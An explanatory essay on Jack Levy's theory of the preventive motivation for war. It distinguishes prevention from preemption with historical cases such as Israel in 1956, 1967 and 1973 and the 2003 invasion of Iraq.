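# Preventive motivation and windows of opportunity: Jack Levy's account of why declining states consider war

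## What is the preventive motivation, and what question was Levy answering?

The preventive motivation for war is the wish to fight a rival now because leaders expect their state to lose military strength relative to that rival and fear what will follow. Jack Levy, a political scientist at Rutgers University who mainly studies the causes of war between states, defined the idea in a 1987 article and has continued to write about it, though the reasoning behind it is much older.

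The balance of power between states changes constantly because economies, populations and armies grow at different speeds. Realists, the scholars who explain world politics mainly by states' power and their need for security, have long treated this uneven growth as a major cause of war. Schweller observed in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that, on a strict reading of realist logic, a dominant state in decline should attack its challenger out of prudence. Yet power shifts have only sometimes ended in war. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century without a war between them. Levy's *Preventive War* (2011) discusses that case alongside two from the Cold War, when American leaders took no military action to stop first the Soviet Union and then China from building nuclear weapons. Japan, by contrast, went to war with Russia in 1904, partly because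 its leaders worried about how much force Russia could send to East Asia once the trans-Siberian railway was complete.

A change in the balance of power cannot explain a war on its own. Levy wanted to know how such a change can lead to war, and he looked for the answer in what the leaders of the weakening state expect and fear.

### Growing and declining at once

"Decline" here means decline relative to a particular rival. For example, one state might start with 100 units of military power and grow by 2 per cent a year, while its rival starts with 60 and grows by 6 per cent. After ten years the first state has about 122 units and the rival about 107. The rival overtakes it during the fourteenth year, and after twenty years leads by about 192 to 149. The first state grew every year and ended almost 50 per cent stronger, but its power fell from five-thirds of its rival's to about three-quarters.

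Scholars in this field call the first state the declining state, the second the rising state, and the moment of overtaking a power transition. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), points out in a note that a state whose capabilities are increasing may still have a reason for preventive action if its adversary is growing faster. The declining state also need not be the strongest in the world or even in its region, although Levy thought preventive action might be more common among leading states. The fear can arise even without a complete transition, because a smaller shift can still reduce the stronger state's bargaining power, especially when the rival is about to cross a military threshold such as acquiring a nuclear weapon.

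### Who starts the war?

Many writers before Levy linked shifting power to war, but they disagreed about which side would start it. The earliest was Thucydides, the Athenian historian of the fifth century BCE, who traced the Peloponnesian War to the growth of Athenian power and the fear this caused in Sparta. In both his account and Levy's, the established power fears the rising one.

A. F. K. Organski, who first set out power transition theory in 1958, expected the rising challenger to start the war, rather than the declining dominant state. In his theory, the dominant state uses its strength to build an international order that suits it, and the challenger may be dissatisfied with its place in that order. As the challenger approaches parity, it gains the means to force a change.

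One objection to this is that a challenger confident of being stronger in ten years has a good reason to wait. Levy supported the objection with psychology experiments in which people tended to choose a certain gain over a gamble with a higher expected value (typically 20 to 30 per cent higher). Similarly, a rising state with a near-certain gain ahead should avoid gambling on a war. The experiments concern individuals choosing between lotteries, so they apply to governments only by analogy, but the argument for waiting doesn't depend on them. Levy granted that a rapid rise might tempt a challenger to fight, but he thought the narrowing gap had a larger effect on the stronger state.

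In a 1981 book on war and change in world politics, Robert Gilpin allowed that the declining leader might be the one to attack. His subject was hegemonic war, a war over who will design and run the international order. A summary of hegemonic war theory in the journal Russia in Global Affairs describes two ways such a war can begin once bargaining has failed. The challenger may conclude that its demands have gone unmet and that it is now strong enough to gain by fighting. Or the declining hegemon may believe that war is inevitable and better fought sooner. Levy thought the leading state would have an especially strong incentive for prevention, because it has a disproportionate say in how the system distributes benefits and so has more to lose.

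These two theories are easy to confuse, and readers may know both through a third idea, the "Thucydides's Trap" that Graham Allison popularised in a 2017 book on China and the United States. Allison claims that the relative rise and decline of major powers creates strong pressure towards conflict, though creative statecraft can still avert it. In *Roundtable XII-2*, DiCicco, Chong and colleagues (2020) discuss Steve Chan's book-length critique of Allison, and several of them, including Levy, caution against equating the trap with power transition theory. The two older theories also developed with surprisingly little contact. DiCicco points out that Gilpin's book cites Organski once, in a footnote. Levy's own subject is narrower than any of these, since it is a single motive of the declining side, which can operate between two states whether or not world leadership is at stake.

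Historians had meanwhile been using the idea without much theory. A. J. P. Taylor, in his history of European diplomacy from 1848 to 1918, and Paul Schroeder, in a 1972 essay on the origins of the First World War, both treated preventive war as common among great powers. If they were right, the subject was important, but their claim was hard to assess because writers meant different things by the term. Levy's notes point to eight other authors with their own definitions.

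### Levy's definition

On Levy's definition, the preventive motivation arises when political leaders believe that their state is losing military "power and potential" compared with a rival on the rise, and fear what this will lead to. He treats it as an "intervening variable" between a change in the balance of power and the outbreak of war. He distinguishes it from preemption, which means striking first because the adversary seems about to attack.

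Leaders act on the trend they perceive, and they can misjudge it. Two rivals can therefore each believe they are the one in decline, though on an objective measure of relative power this should be impossible, since one side's loss is the other's gain. Levy suggests that this may have happened before the Franco-Prussian War of 1870, when French leaders feared a rising Prussia while Prussian leaders worried about the effect of French army reforms. It can also happen when one government focuses on the regional balance of power and the other on the global balance. In 1941 Japan's leaders may have been trying to secure a regional superiority that they expected to lose to the United States, while American leaders saw an expanding Japan eroding their global position.

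The same emphasis on perception means that a war can be preventive even if the rival never intended to attack. Fritz Fischer, the German historian who argued that Germany's leaders bore the main guilt for the First World War, counted a war as preventive only if the target had really meant to attack within a few years. Levy rejected this test as too restrictive, and as self-serving because it made it easier for Fischer to call the German decision plain aggression. The concept describes the motive of the state that acts, so the relevant evidence is what that state's leaders believed.

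In the phrase "power and potential," power means the forces a state has, or will soon have, in the field, and potential means the economic and demographic base from which it could build more. The two can change separately. Levy later illustrated the difference with Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried chiefly about the Russian forces that would be ready by 1917, and Japan in 1941, whose leaders worried most about a shortage of resources and their inability to keep pace with the American economy.

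Fear is the other half of the definition, and it separates the preventive motivation from opportunism. In this literature, a window of opportunity is a period in which a state can attack with an advantage it expects to lose, and a window of vulnerability is one in which it expects to be exposed to a stronger rival. But a state can also attack simply because its enemy is weak now, with no view about the future. Levy criticised Richard Ned Lebow's earlier comparison of cases on this ground, because he thought it rested more on favourable balances of power than on fear of an approaching shift. He also kept the spoils of victory separate from the preventive motivation, since they may be a powerful reason to fight but would exist whether or not the state was declining.

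Levy treats the preventive motive as an intervening variable between a shift in power and war. The shift affects what leaders expect and fear, which can make them want to fight now, and that may lead to war. But leaders may not notice the shift, or may notice it and not be afraid. They may also feel the motive and still choose another remedy. According to an article in Military Strategy Magazine on Bismarck's thinking about preventive war, declining states have in most historical cases counterbalanced a rising power with more weapons, more soldiers and better technology. They can also look for allies or try to revive their own economy. Levy's working hypothesis was that great powers hesitate to entrust their long-term security to allies, because alliances tend to be short-lived and too dependent on domestic politics and personalities. An alliance also does not stop the rival's growth, whereas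 an attack sometimes offers the hope of doing so. Levy admitted that a full model would have to include these alternatives, but in 1987 he set them aside to study the motive by itself.

This arrangement offers an answer to the puzzle because, if the motive varies, the same sort of power shift can produce a war in one case and an arms programme in another. But a motive is much harder to observe than a ratio of army sizes. Levy points out that a government may launch an ordinary war of aggression and then, for diplomatic and domestic reasons, present it as a necessary step against a rising enemy. Telling the two apart requires finding out what the leaders actually wanted, usually by working through the records of their deliberations.

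### What declining states fear

Levy names three consequences in the 2011 article: less bargaining leverage, growing demands from the adversary, and a greater risk of having to fight later in worse circumstances.

Leverage comes first because states settle most disputes without fighting, on terms that depend partly on how each side would fare in a war. As the rival's likely margin of victory grows, the declining state must concede more to avoid war, and its losses can be large even if the two never fight.

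The second fear is that the rival will keep demanding concessions. A rival that is satisfied this year may be stronger next year and ask for more, and its promises are hard to rely on once the balance of power has shifted. The summary in Russia in Global Affairs describes how a declining hegemon may see this as "death on the installment plan". How much leaders worry about this depends on what they think the rival wants. An unresolved territorial dispute or a long rivalry makes escalating demands seem more likely.

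If leaders think that a war will probably come anyway, they will prefer to fight it when their odds are better. In 1914, German military leaders were confident that they could beat Russia alone for years to come, but they feared that by 1917 they might no longer be able to win a two-front war against Russia and France. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, had said in 1912 that he believed war was unavoidable, and "the sooner the better". Levy interprets such talk of inevitability as a belief that war is very probable.

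In all three cases, the underlying issue on the preventive path to war is power, and the immediate dispute, such as one over a border or a succession, is secondary.

Other scholars would add to the list. Jonathan Renshon includes a loss of status or prestige among the threats that may prompt preventive action. Schroeder, replying to Levy in 2011, argued that some states have fought preventive wars mainly because they feared a breakdown of international order, and that they aimed more to restore the order than to destroy the opponent's strength. Levy kept to relative military power because if one term covers too many kinds of fear, it becomes harder to work out which of them caused a war. His definition therefore excludes a war of the sort Schroeder describes, even if its leaders reasoned throughout that it was better to fight now than later.

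### From the 1987 article to 2014

Levy's 1987 article in *World Politics* defined the preventive motivation and offered hypotheses about what makes it stronger. The article grew partly out of a 1985 conference paper in which Levy and Rick Collis made a first attempt to test the idea against historical cases.

Levy's next major text on the subject, a 2001–02 article in *Security Studies* with Joseph Gochal, was a detailed case study of Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt, the Sinai campaign. Egypt had arranged to buy Czech arms in 1955. Israeli leaders believed that a second round of war was inevitable, and they had failed to obtain comparable weapons from France or the United States. The case was also relevant to a claim in Schweller's article that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. Levy addressed that claim directly in "Preventive War and Democratic Politics" (2008), which his Rutgers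 University curriculum vitae (2023) lists as his presidential address to the International Studies Association. He judged the absolute claim too strong but found it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states. He also explained why he objected to treating "preventive war" as a type of war.

Levy's 2011 article, which introduces a set of commentaries by historians and political scientists, describes preventive war as a strategy of using military force to forestall an adverse shift in power. The preventive motivation is the wish to forestall that shift, and preventive war is one way a government may act on it. Levy thought the field had more a collection of separate hypotheses, each tying one factor to war, than a developed theory, though he made a partial exception for Dale Copeland's work. Nobody had worked out which kinds of power shift frighten leaders most. Few had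 studied the rising state either, and Levy asked why Russia's leaders were confrontational in 1914 when they could have delayed until their army was ready.

Levy returned to the German side of that crisis in a 2014 chapter on the sources of preventive logic in German decision-making, published in a volume he edited with John Vasquez. In 2017, he and the historian William Mulligan published an article on how Russia, the target, responded.

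Scholars still apply the idea to new wars. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) applies it to Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, explicitly taking the theory as valid and using it to make sense of an incomplete set of facts. This approach may well help explain the invasion, but it cannot test whether fear of decline leads to war.

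## How does prevention differ from preemption?

In everyday speech, people call almost any attack that heads off a danger "preemptive". Scholars of war use the word only when a state strikes because it believes its adversary is about to attack, usually within days or weeks. A state with a preventive motivation may not expect an attack soon. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes preemption as a wish to strike first instead of second, and prevention as a wish to fight sooner instead of later.

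Suppose a state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war if it strikes first and a 40 per cent chance if its rival does, and it expects the same odds in five years. If it learns that the rival will attack on Friday, it has a reason to attack on Thursday. Without such news it has no reason to hurry, because waiting does not worsen its odds. Now suppose the state has a 60 per cent chance this year, whoever strikes first, and expects only a 40 per cent chance in five years. It has a reason to fight soon even if the rival is not planning to attack, but it gains nothing from striking first.

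| | Prevention | Preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A rival's growing power and what it may do with it | An attack that seems about to come |
| Time horizon | Usually years | Usually days or weeks |
| Aim | To stop or slow a shift in power | To gain the advantage of the first blow |
| Does the attacker want war? | Yes, in the short term | Often not, but it sees no way out |
| Must it strike first? | No, it may prefer to provoke the rival | Yes |

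When Levy writes that a preventer "wants war", he means that it would demand enormous concessions in exchange for peace and offer few or none itself. A small concession wouldn't help, because the rival would keep growing stronger. A preemptor may well prefer peace, and would no longer have a reason to attack if it became convinced that the enemy's army was standing down.

A state that wants a preventive war can let its adversary start it, but a preemptor can't, because it would lose the advantage of striking first. Levy notes that preventers sometimes try to provoke the adversary into attacking so that the adversary takes the blame, and that German leaders in 1914 insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister when it attacked Egypt in 1956, had also hoped that the Arab side would begin the war. According to RAND, he feared that Western arms suppliers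 would punish Israel for attacking.

The difference in timing also changes what leaders have to work out. Leaders considering preemption can try to count the enemy's existing forces, but they must judge whether its preparations mean that it will attack. Those considering preventive war must forecast forces that don't exist yet. They seldom have reports that the rival plans to attack years from now, so they tend to judge its intentions by general beliefs about its leader, ideology or form of government. RAND points out that much can happen to avert a distant attack, and that a state that fears one can usually preempt later if the enemy does start to prepare. A more distant threat therefore weakens the case for preemption, but leaders may still see a case for prevention if they believe their position will be worse later.

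The remedies differ too. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, warned that American bombers stationed close to the Soviet Union would tempt Soviet leaders to attack them in a crisis. Both superpowers later put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, where many could survive a first strike. Each side then had less to gain from striking first, and so less reason to preempt. Protecting missiles does not slow the rival's growth that motivates prevention, although a state that can always retaliate may have less to fear from decline.

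### Israel in June 1967

The standard example of preemption is the Six-Day War, which Israel began on 5 June 1967 by attacking Egypt's air force.

The crisis grew out of clashes between Israel and Syria. On 7 April Israeli pilots shot down six Syrian fighters, and in May Israeli leaders made threats that many in the Arab world took as signs of a coming invasion. On 13 May the Soviet Union told Egypt that ten to twelve Israeli brigades were massing near the Syrian border. Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, sent his chief of staff to check. The chief of staff found nothing to confirm the report, but by then Egyptian troops were already moving into the Sinai Peninsula. Nasser then demanded that UN peacekeepers leave Sinai, and on 22 May he announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran, Israel's sea route to the south.

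Israel's government spent about three weeks considering alternatives. It called up reserves, which disrupted the economy, and waited to see whether the United States could organise an international fleet to reopen the straits. Few countries wanted to take part, and a fleet would not have removed the Egyptian army from Sinai. Israeli leaders quickly rejected letting Egypt attack first because they expected heavier casualties and an opening battle on Egypt's terms.

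The military argument for striking was mainly about airfields. The Israeli air force had a detailed plan, called Focus, to destroy Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol thought the first five minutes of a war would decide it, and that the question was "who will attack the other's airfields first". This is a clear example of preemptive reasoning. Once American opposition had softened, the cabinet voted for war on 4 June, and the next morning's raids destroyed most of the Egyptian air force before it could take off.

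Yet Egypt may not have been about to attack. A historian quoted by RAND says commentators generally agree that Nasser neither wanted nor planned a war, but took brinkmanship too far. Levy classifies an attack by what the attacker believed, so if Israeli leaders thought an Egyptian attack was imminent, they were preempting even if they were mistaken. The US Defense Department has used a stricter definition that requires "incontrovertible evidence" of an imminent enemy attack. RAND considers this too narrow for most analysis, because a state that thinks an attack is likely has the same motive to strike first as a state that is certain of one.

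The evidence about Israeli beliefs is mixed. Some leaders thought Egypt was about to bomb the nuclear reactor at Dimona, after Egyptian reconnaissance aircraft twice flew over it. But the government also worried that doing nothing would weaken Israel's ability to deter future attacks, and on 2 June the new defence minister, Moshe Dayan, widened the objective from limited aims to the destruction of Egypt's entire military. The government could have had both of these longer-term concerns even if it expected no attack that week. RAND nevertheless calls 1967 arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the previous hundred years. Eshkol's remark about the airfields supports calling the war preemptive, but "unambiguously" seems too strong.

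### Israel in October 1973

Six years later, Israel had much better evidence of a coming attack and chose to wait for it. Israeli intelligence had long considered war unlikely. Then the families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Cairo and Damascus, aerial photographs showed Egyptian and Syrian deployments, and a trusted Egyptian source warned that war was close. At about midnight on 5–6 October, Israel received his second message, which warned that the attack would come before dark on the 6th.

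Early that morning the chief of staff, David Elazar, proposed mobilising some 200,000 troops and bombing Syrian airfields and anti-aircraft missile sites. Dayan wanted to call up only about 50,000 and opposed a first strike. Prime Minister Golda Meir approved a call-up of 100,000 to 120,000 but rejected the strike. "If we strike first, we won't get help from anybody," she said.

Meir was still not completely sure that Egypt and Syria were about to attack, but RAND attributes her decision not to strike first mainly to fear of the American reaction. The United States was not convinced that an attack was coming. If Israel struck first, Egypt and Syria could claim that they were only responding, and Israel could not prove otherwise. Dayan worried that even a full mobilisation would let them say they had felt threatened.

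Waiting was also less dangerous for Israel in 1973 than in 1967, because the territory it had captured in 1967 gave it a buffer. Levy uses the 1973 case to illustrate how a stronger state may have an incentive to let its adversary strike first, a risk that a weaker state can rarely take. Israel suffered more casualties because it waited, and the war was probably longer. RAND still judges that the decision made sense, because Israel needed American support during the fighting and in the negotiations afterwards.

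### Are preemptive incentives always mutual?

Stephen Van Evera and Jack Snyder, two political scientists who wrote about the outbreak of the First World War in the mid-1980s, had distinguished the concepts differently, arguing that in preemption both sides have an incentive to strike first, while in prevention only one side has an incentive to fight now. If striking first brings an advantage, either side can try to take it, but when power is moving from one state to another, only the state losing it should be in a hurry to fight.

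Levy thought that a state expecting an attack may still do better by waiting, as Israel's leaders concluded in 1973. He also thought that two states can each have preventive fears about the other, as France and Prussia may have had in 1870.

His point about prevention follows directly from defining the motive by what leaders perceive, but his point about preemption is harder to assess, partly because it depends on what counts as an incentive. Israel had a military reason to strike first in 1973, but stronger political reasons not to. The example is also imperfect because, on RAND's account, Egypt attacked to break a political deadlock and regain lost territory, not to preempt an Israeli attack.

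### Cases that fall between the two

In 1756 Frederick the Great of Prussia invaded Saxony, beginning the Seven Years' War in Europe, because he believed a coalition led by Austria and Russia was forming to attack him. Levy found such cases awkward to classify. A new coalition can change the balance of power much faster than economic growth can, and war may follow soon after the coalition forms. The more certain Frederick became that the coalition would form, the more his situation resembled that of a leader facing an imminent attack.

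Levy describes the invasion as the preemption of a coalition before it had formed. In another note, he says that the preventive motivation was important in the same war because Frederick thought the war was inevitable. France's attack on Austria in 1792, which began the French Revolutionary Wars, is similarly hard to classify. Levy treats it as the preemption of a coalition that already existed, whereas RAND lists it among preventive wars between major powers.

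Levy argues that the less time a state has to try remedies short of war, the more its situation resembles preemption and the greater its incentive to use force. A state that expects to fall behind in fifteen years can try such remedies, but if it has only one year, most of them will come too late. Sometimes the last chance to act comes long before the danger itself. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 because its leaders wanted to strike before the reactor contained nuclear fuel.

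A state can have preventive and preemptive motives at once, as RAND believes Germany did in 1914. Levy considered this combination particularly destabilising. He thought the preemptive motive was generally stronger, and a government that already fears decline has less reason to hold back when a crisis gives it an incentive to strike first. It may also be less willing to give the other side the benefit of the doubt.

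Prevention and preemption can also motivate opposite sides of the same war. Suppose a declining state wants to fight and makes threatening moves until its rival, fearing an attack, strikes first. The rival has preempted, but the war also has a preventive cause. Levy points out that an outside observer couldn't distinguish this from a case in which the declining state never wanted war, because both governments might behave the same way in either case. A historian would need evidence of whether the declining state's leaders hoped the rival would attack.

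RAND handles borderline cases by grouping prevention and preemption together as "anticipatory attack", and accepts that in some of them the choice of label may not matter much. Levy had a practical reason to keep them separate, since his hypotheses about the preventive motivation are less likely to hold when an attack seems imminent. A single category would also hide any difference in how likely the two are. Levy cited an argument by Richard Betts, a scholar of military strategy, that for most of the nuclear age the likelihood of preventive war had been "close to zero" while that of preemption had been considerably higher.

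### How often do states preempt?

Preemption has rarely started a war, though Cold War strategists worried a great deal about it. In a 1995 article, "Exploding the Powder Keg Myth", the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. He found only three such wars since 1815: the First World War, China's attack on UN forces in Korea in 1950, and the Six-Day War.

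Levy has doubted whether 1914 belongs on this list. In his account, German leaders wanted a war to block Russia's rise, which fits prevention better. RAND reports another objection, that the great powers went to war in 1914 more to keep their alliance commitments than to strike first. Without 1914, Reiter's count falls to two. Van Evera thinks there have been more preemptive wars than Reiter counts, and that they have been so destructive that they would matter even if they were rare.

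The number may be low for several reasons. Reiter argues that leaders know a crisis can create pressure to strike first, so they use diplomacy to avoid a war that neither side wants. Rivals are also seldom certain whether each other's preparations are aggressive or defensive, according to an essay from the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs. Governments planning an attack try to hide it, as Egypt and Syria did in 1973, so the victim may find out too late to preempt it.

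Preventive wars appear to be more common than preemptive ones, but it is difficult to say by how much. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counted both types together among the 79 interstate wars between 1816 and 1997 with more than a thousand battle casualties. His best estimate was that about 23 of these wars (29 per cent) were one or the other, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. Subtracting Reiter's three preemptive wars would leave around 20 preventive wars.

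That subtraction is too simple, however, because the two scholars measured different things. Lindley had no data on how imminent each threat seemed, so he couldn't separate preemption from prevention. His main rule was to include any war that a state content with the status quo started against a state that wanted to change it. This rule would leave out wars started by dissatisfied states that also feared decline, and it could include wars that satisfied states started for other reasons. The datasets contain no evidence of what leaders feared.

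### Why the label matters

Whether a strike is called preemptive or preventive has legal consequences. In 1837 British forces crossed into United States territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. The diplomatic dispute that followed produced a test for when a state may defend itself before an attack has begun. As Lindley summarises it, the feared attack must be imminent, striking first must be necessary, and the response must be proportionate. A preemptive strike can meet these conditions, although lawyers disagree about how far the UN Charter permits one. A preventive war will usually fail the imminence condition, even if the leaders who start it sincerely fear the future.

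Governments therefore have a reason to call preventive attacks preemptive. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for attacks on threats that were not yet imminent, and the American and British governments applied the term to the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which RAND classifies as preventive. Nasser had used it similarly in 1966, when he said Egypt would respond to an Israeli nuclear bomb with "preemptive war".

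## Why does Levy speak of a motive rather than a kind of war?

Levy objects that the phrase "preventive war" combines a cause and its effect in one concept. Anyone who calls a war "preventive" is already saying that it broke out because one side feared decline, so a scholar who starts with that label has assumed part of the answer before investigating why the war happened.

Most wars have several causes. Suppose a government fears a rival's growth, disputes a border province with it, and has just received a promise of help from an ally. If the government attacks, historians have to decide how important the fear must have been for the war to count as preventive. One might require it to be the main cause, while another might accept that it played any part at all. Their lists of preventive wars would differ even if they agreed on the facts.

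Such a list would also leave out governments that considered a preventive war and decided against it. Silverstone (2003) notes in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?* that Presidents Truman and Eisenhower both rejected one as the Soviet Union moved to break the American nuclear monopoly. To find out how often fear of decline leads to war, researchers have to include cases like this, so they have to treat the fear and the war as separate things.

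Levy calls preventive war a strategy. A government can choose a strategy by itself, but whether a war follows depends partly on its adversary. Levy points out that a limited strike can escalate to all-out war if the target responds with force. But neither Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in 1981 nor its attack on a Syrian facility in 2007 led to a war.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

A cause is necessary for a war if the war would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have produced the war whatever the other circumstances. Levy accepts that the label "preventive war" would be justified if the preventive motive were sufficient, but he can think of no actual case where it was. This is unsurprising, since leaders who fear decline still need some prospect of winning, and usually the support of colleagues and the neutrality or help of other states.

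The motive may still have been necessary for some wars, but Levy thinks calling them preventive is misleading if other conditions were necessary too. That is a stricter standard than we apply elsewhere. People call a fire electrical although it also needed oxygen, and this misleads nobody because every fire needs oxygen. Calling a war preventive might be equally harmless if the other conditions were ones every war requires, such as an army that can reach the enemy. The label is misleading when the other conditions were unusual and need their own explanation.

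Levy still uses the term "preventive war" because it is entrenched in the literature and saves words. He uses it to mean either a strategy or a war whose primary cause was the preventive motivation. The second meaning brings back some of the original difficulty. If a war had two necessary causes, removing either would have prevented it, so asking whether the war would have happened without a given cause cannot show which cause was primary.

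### The Sinai campaign of 1956

Levy's example of a war with several necessary conditions is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, which he had studied in detail with Joseph Gochal. The events leading to the attack began on 28 September 1955, when Egypt announced that it would buy weapons from Czechoslovakia, including modern aircraft and tanks. Levy classes the sale as a step-level shift, a sudden rather than gradual increase in military power.

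Israeli leaders saw the arms deal as a turning point. According to a review in Middle East Quarterly, the historian Mordechai Bar-On's *The Gates of Gaza* found that Ben-Gurion and his colleagues believed the path to war began that month. The deal also gave the Soviet Union an active role in the region. Some Israeli politicians argued openly for fighting before the balance changed. JTA's *Centrist Leader Does Not Rule Out Preventive War by Israel* reported that at first only the Herut party had called for a war before the weapons arrived. Then Peretz Bernstein, a former minister who led the General Zionist Party, wrote that Israel could not rule out such a war, since the alternative was to wait until the Arab countries were strong enough to destroy it.

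Because Israeli leaders expected a second round of war, they thought delay meant fighting later against a better-armed enemy. They also tried to get arms of their own but, on Levy's account, failed. On 12 April 1956, after the Americans had turned Israel down, Ben-Gurion (1956), in *Israel appeals to France*, asked the French prime minister, Guy Mollet, for weapons to restore the balance, writing that Egypt must not keep its superiority in aircraft and armour. So he was still pursuing a remedy other than war more than six months after the Czech deal.

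Levy's statement that Israel failed to get French arms is open to question. The Spectator (1959) described a major arms deal between Israel and France as essential to the Sinai campaign, and disputed the common assumption that Israel had sought French arms in response to the Czech sale. If that is right, Levy's statement can describe only part of the period. French weapons would have made waiting less dangerous for Israel, because it would no longer have expected to fall so far behind, but they would also have improved its chances in a war fought soon.

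Israel did not attack until 29 October 1956, thirteen months after the Czech deal. If fear of the new weapons had been enough, one might have expected a war sooner, before Egypt had received them and learned to use them. By October Israel had gained two partners, Britain and France, which wanted to take back control of the Suez Canal after Nasser nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. That month their representatives met Ben-Gurion at Sèvres, near Paris, and agreed a secret plan, which Avi Shlaim describes in *The Protocol of Sèvres, 1956*. Israel would attack the Egyptian army near the canal, giving Britain and France a pretext to intervene.

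Ben-Gurion had at first refused to start an all-out war merely to provide that pretext. He feared that Israel would have to fight alone for several days before the British and French arrived. Golani (2010) records in *The Sinai War and Suez Crisis, 1956-7* that their air forces joined in after two days and their troops landed on 5 November.

Had Egypt not bought the Czech arms, Israel would have had less reason to prefer war in 1956 to a war later, and Levy treats this preventive motive as necessary for the attack. Without the Sèvres plan, Israel would have faced Egypt alone, which it had avoided for thirteen months, so the plan also seems to have been necessary, at least for a war that October. But Britain and France had their own reasons for fighting, which Israel's fear of Egyptian tanks doesn't explain. Calling the whole episode a preventive war therefore describes at most one of the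 three attackers.

### How can a historian establish the motive?

To distinguish fear of the future from a wish for territory, a historian needs evidence of what the leaders expected to happen if they waited, and of whether that expectation affected their decision.

Private records made before the decision are usually the best evidence, because leaders have less reason to mislead their own staff than the public. But private documents can also be written to persuade. Ben-Gurion's letter to Mollet was a request for arms, so he had good reason to make the danger sound grave. Bar-On's material is useful because he worked from an office diary of the time, turned it into a classified account a year later, and returned to the subject some thirty years afterwards with newly declassified documents. Comparing such versions can reveal an explanation that the participants thought of only later.

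Governments can also destroy the evidence. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, ordered Britain's copy of the Sèvres agreement destroyed, and denied for the rest of his life that he had known Israel would attack. The French lost their copy, and the Israeli one stayed locked in an archive until 1996, when researchers got permission to photocopy it. A historian who relied on Eden's statements would have misunderstood how the war began.

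The order of events also matters, because a shift in power cannot be the original reason for a war that leaders had settled on before they learned of the shift. This is a serious challenge to the usual account of 1956. *The domestic sources of Israel's decision to launch the 1956 Sinai campaign* (2015) traces the war partly to an economic crisis caused by mass immigration in 1948–1951. On this view, the crisis led to a "war coalition" of Ben-Gurion, the bosses of his party and the army, who had different interests but could each advance them through a war. The coalition took shape between 1953 and 1956, beginning well before the Czech deal. The preventive motive was not necessary if the coalition's members would have attacked in 1956 anyway, but it could have been necessary if they had only a general wish for war and the arms deal turned that wish into a decision.

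A third kind of evidence concerns what leaders knew about the rival. Laron's *Logic dictates that they may attack when they feel they can win* uses Czechoslovak and Soviet reports to show that the Egyptian army was having serious difficulty absorbing its new weapons. This weakens the claim that Egypt was ready to attack in 1956. It weakens the preventive explanation less, since a preventive attacker would want to fight a rival that cannot yet use its weapons. Evidence against the preventive motive would have to show that Israeli leaders expected Egypt to remain weak.

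A historian can also look at which remedies a government tried or refused. Leaders who fear a shift in power should be interested in ways to stop or offset it that are less drastic than war, as Ben-Gurion was when he asked for French arms. If they refused a remedy they thought would work, they probably wanted something else from the war. Their refusal is weaker evidence of this if they thought the remedy would fail.

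War aims are harder to interpret. Israel's stated purpose in 1956 was to stop Egypt from blocking its shipping through the Straits of Tiran and the Suez Canal, but Quillette's *Reshaping the Middle East* (2026) counts the campaign as one of three Israeli wars planned to rearrange the regional order. Bass, in *A Surprise Out of Zion?*, writes that Israel was determined to overthrow Nasser. Israel may have wanted to remove him to keep Egypt from using its new strength, or it may have wanted him gone even if Egypt had been weak, so the aim doesn't show which motive Israel had. Benny Morris, by contrast, presents Israel's part in the war as the direct continuation of its border clashes with Egypt, in which case the arms deal would explain less.

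### Iraq in 2003

Israel's public case for war in 1956 was about shipping, and its preventive reasoning was mostly private. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the American government made the preventive argument in public. Levy writes that American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a primary rationale for the war. This is a claim about their public justification, which may have differed from their motive.

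The argument itself was coherent. As Silverstone explained shortly before the invasion, Iraq could not match the United States, but with nuclear weapons it could threaten American troops and allies in the region. A future war would then do the United States more harm, and Saddam Hussein might feel freer to extend his influence over the Gulf. That is a limited shift in power that crosses a military threshold, and leaders who feared it would have had a preventive motive in Levy's sense.

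But an administration that wanted the war for other reasons could have made the same argument. The Bush administration certainly thought about presentation. Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, explained the timing of the public campaign by saying that you don't introduce new products in August. The Carnegie Council's *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* reports a pre-war survey in which 66 per cent of Americans preferred deterrence and 25 per cent preferred preventive war. Support for preventive war rose sharply when the question described a specific threat, which gave the administration a reason to stress particular dangers. None of this shows that the president's fears were insincere, since governments also advertise policies they believe in.

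An argument can also help cause a war even if the people making it have other motives. The resolution authorising force passed with the support of 77 per cent of the Senate and 69 per cent of the House of Representatives. Silverstone found that most supporters linked Iraq to future terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction, although they generally admitted that this threat was vague, hard to prove and not immediate. Even if the president wanted to invade for some unrelated reason, this fear would have been necessary for the authorisation if Congress would have refused without it. Researchers therefore have to ask whose motive mattered at each stage, and to remember that speeches in Congress are public justifications too.

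Democratic leaders often need public and political support for war. Reiter notes that Israel's decision to attack in 1956 was popular and had the political opposition's approval. Supporters of a war may back it for different reasons, which is another difficulty with naming the war after a single motive.

### How broad should the definition be?

The fear of terrorism in the Iraq debate fits Levy's definition poorly. Members of Congress feared a devastating attack on the United States, which Iraq might assist without ever becoming a serious military rival. Jonathan Renshon's definition would cover this fear. In *Why Leaders Choose War*, he defines prevention as an action "fought to forestall a grave national security threat", which is broad enough to include lost prestige as well.

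Paul Schroeder disagrees with Levy more narrowly. He accepts the better-now-than-later logic and the reliance on military force, but he would extend the concept to wars fought mainly to "rescue, restore and stabilize the threatened international order".

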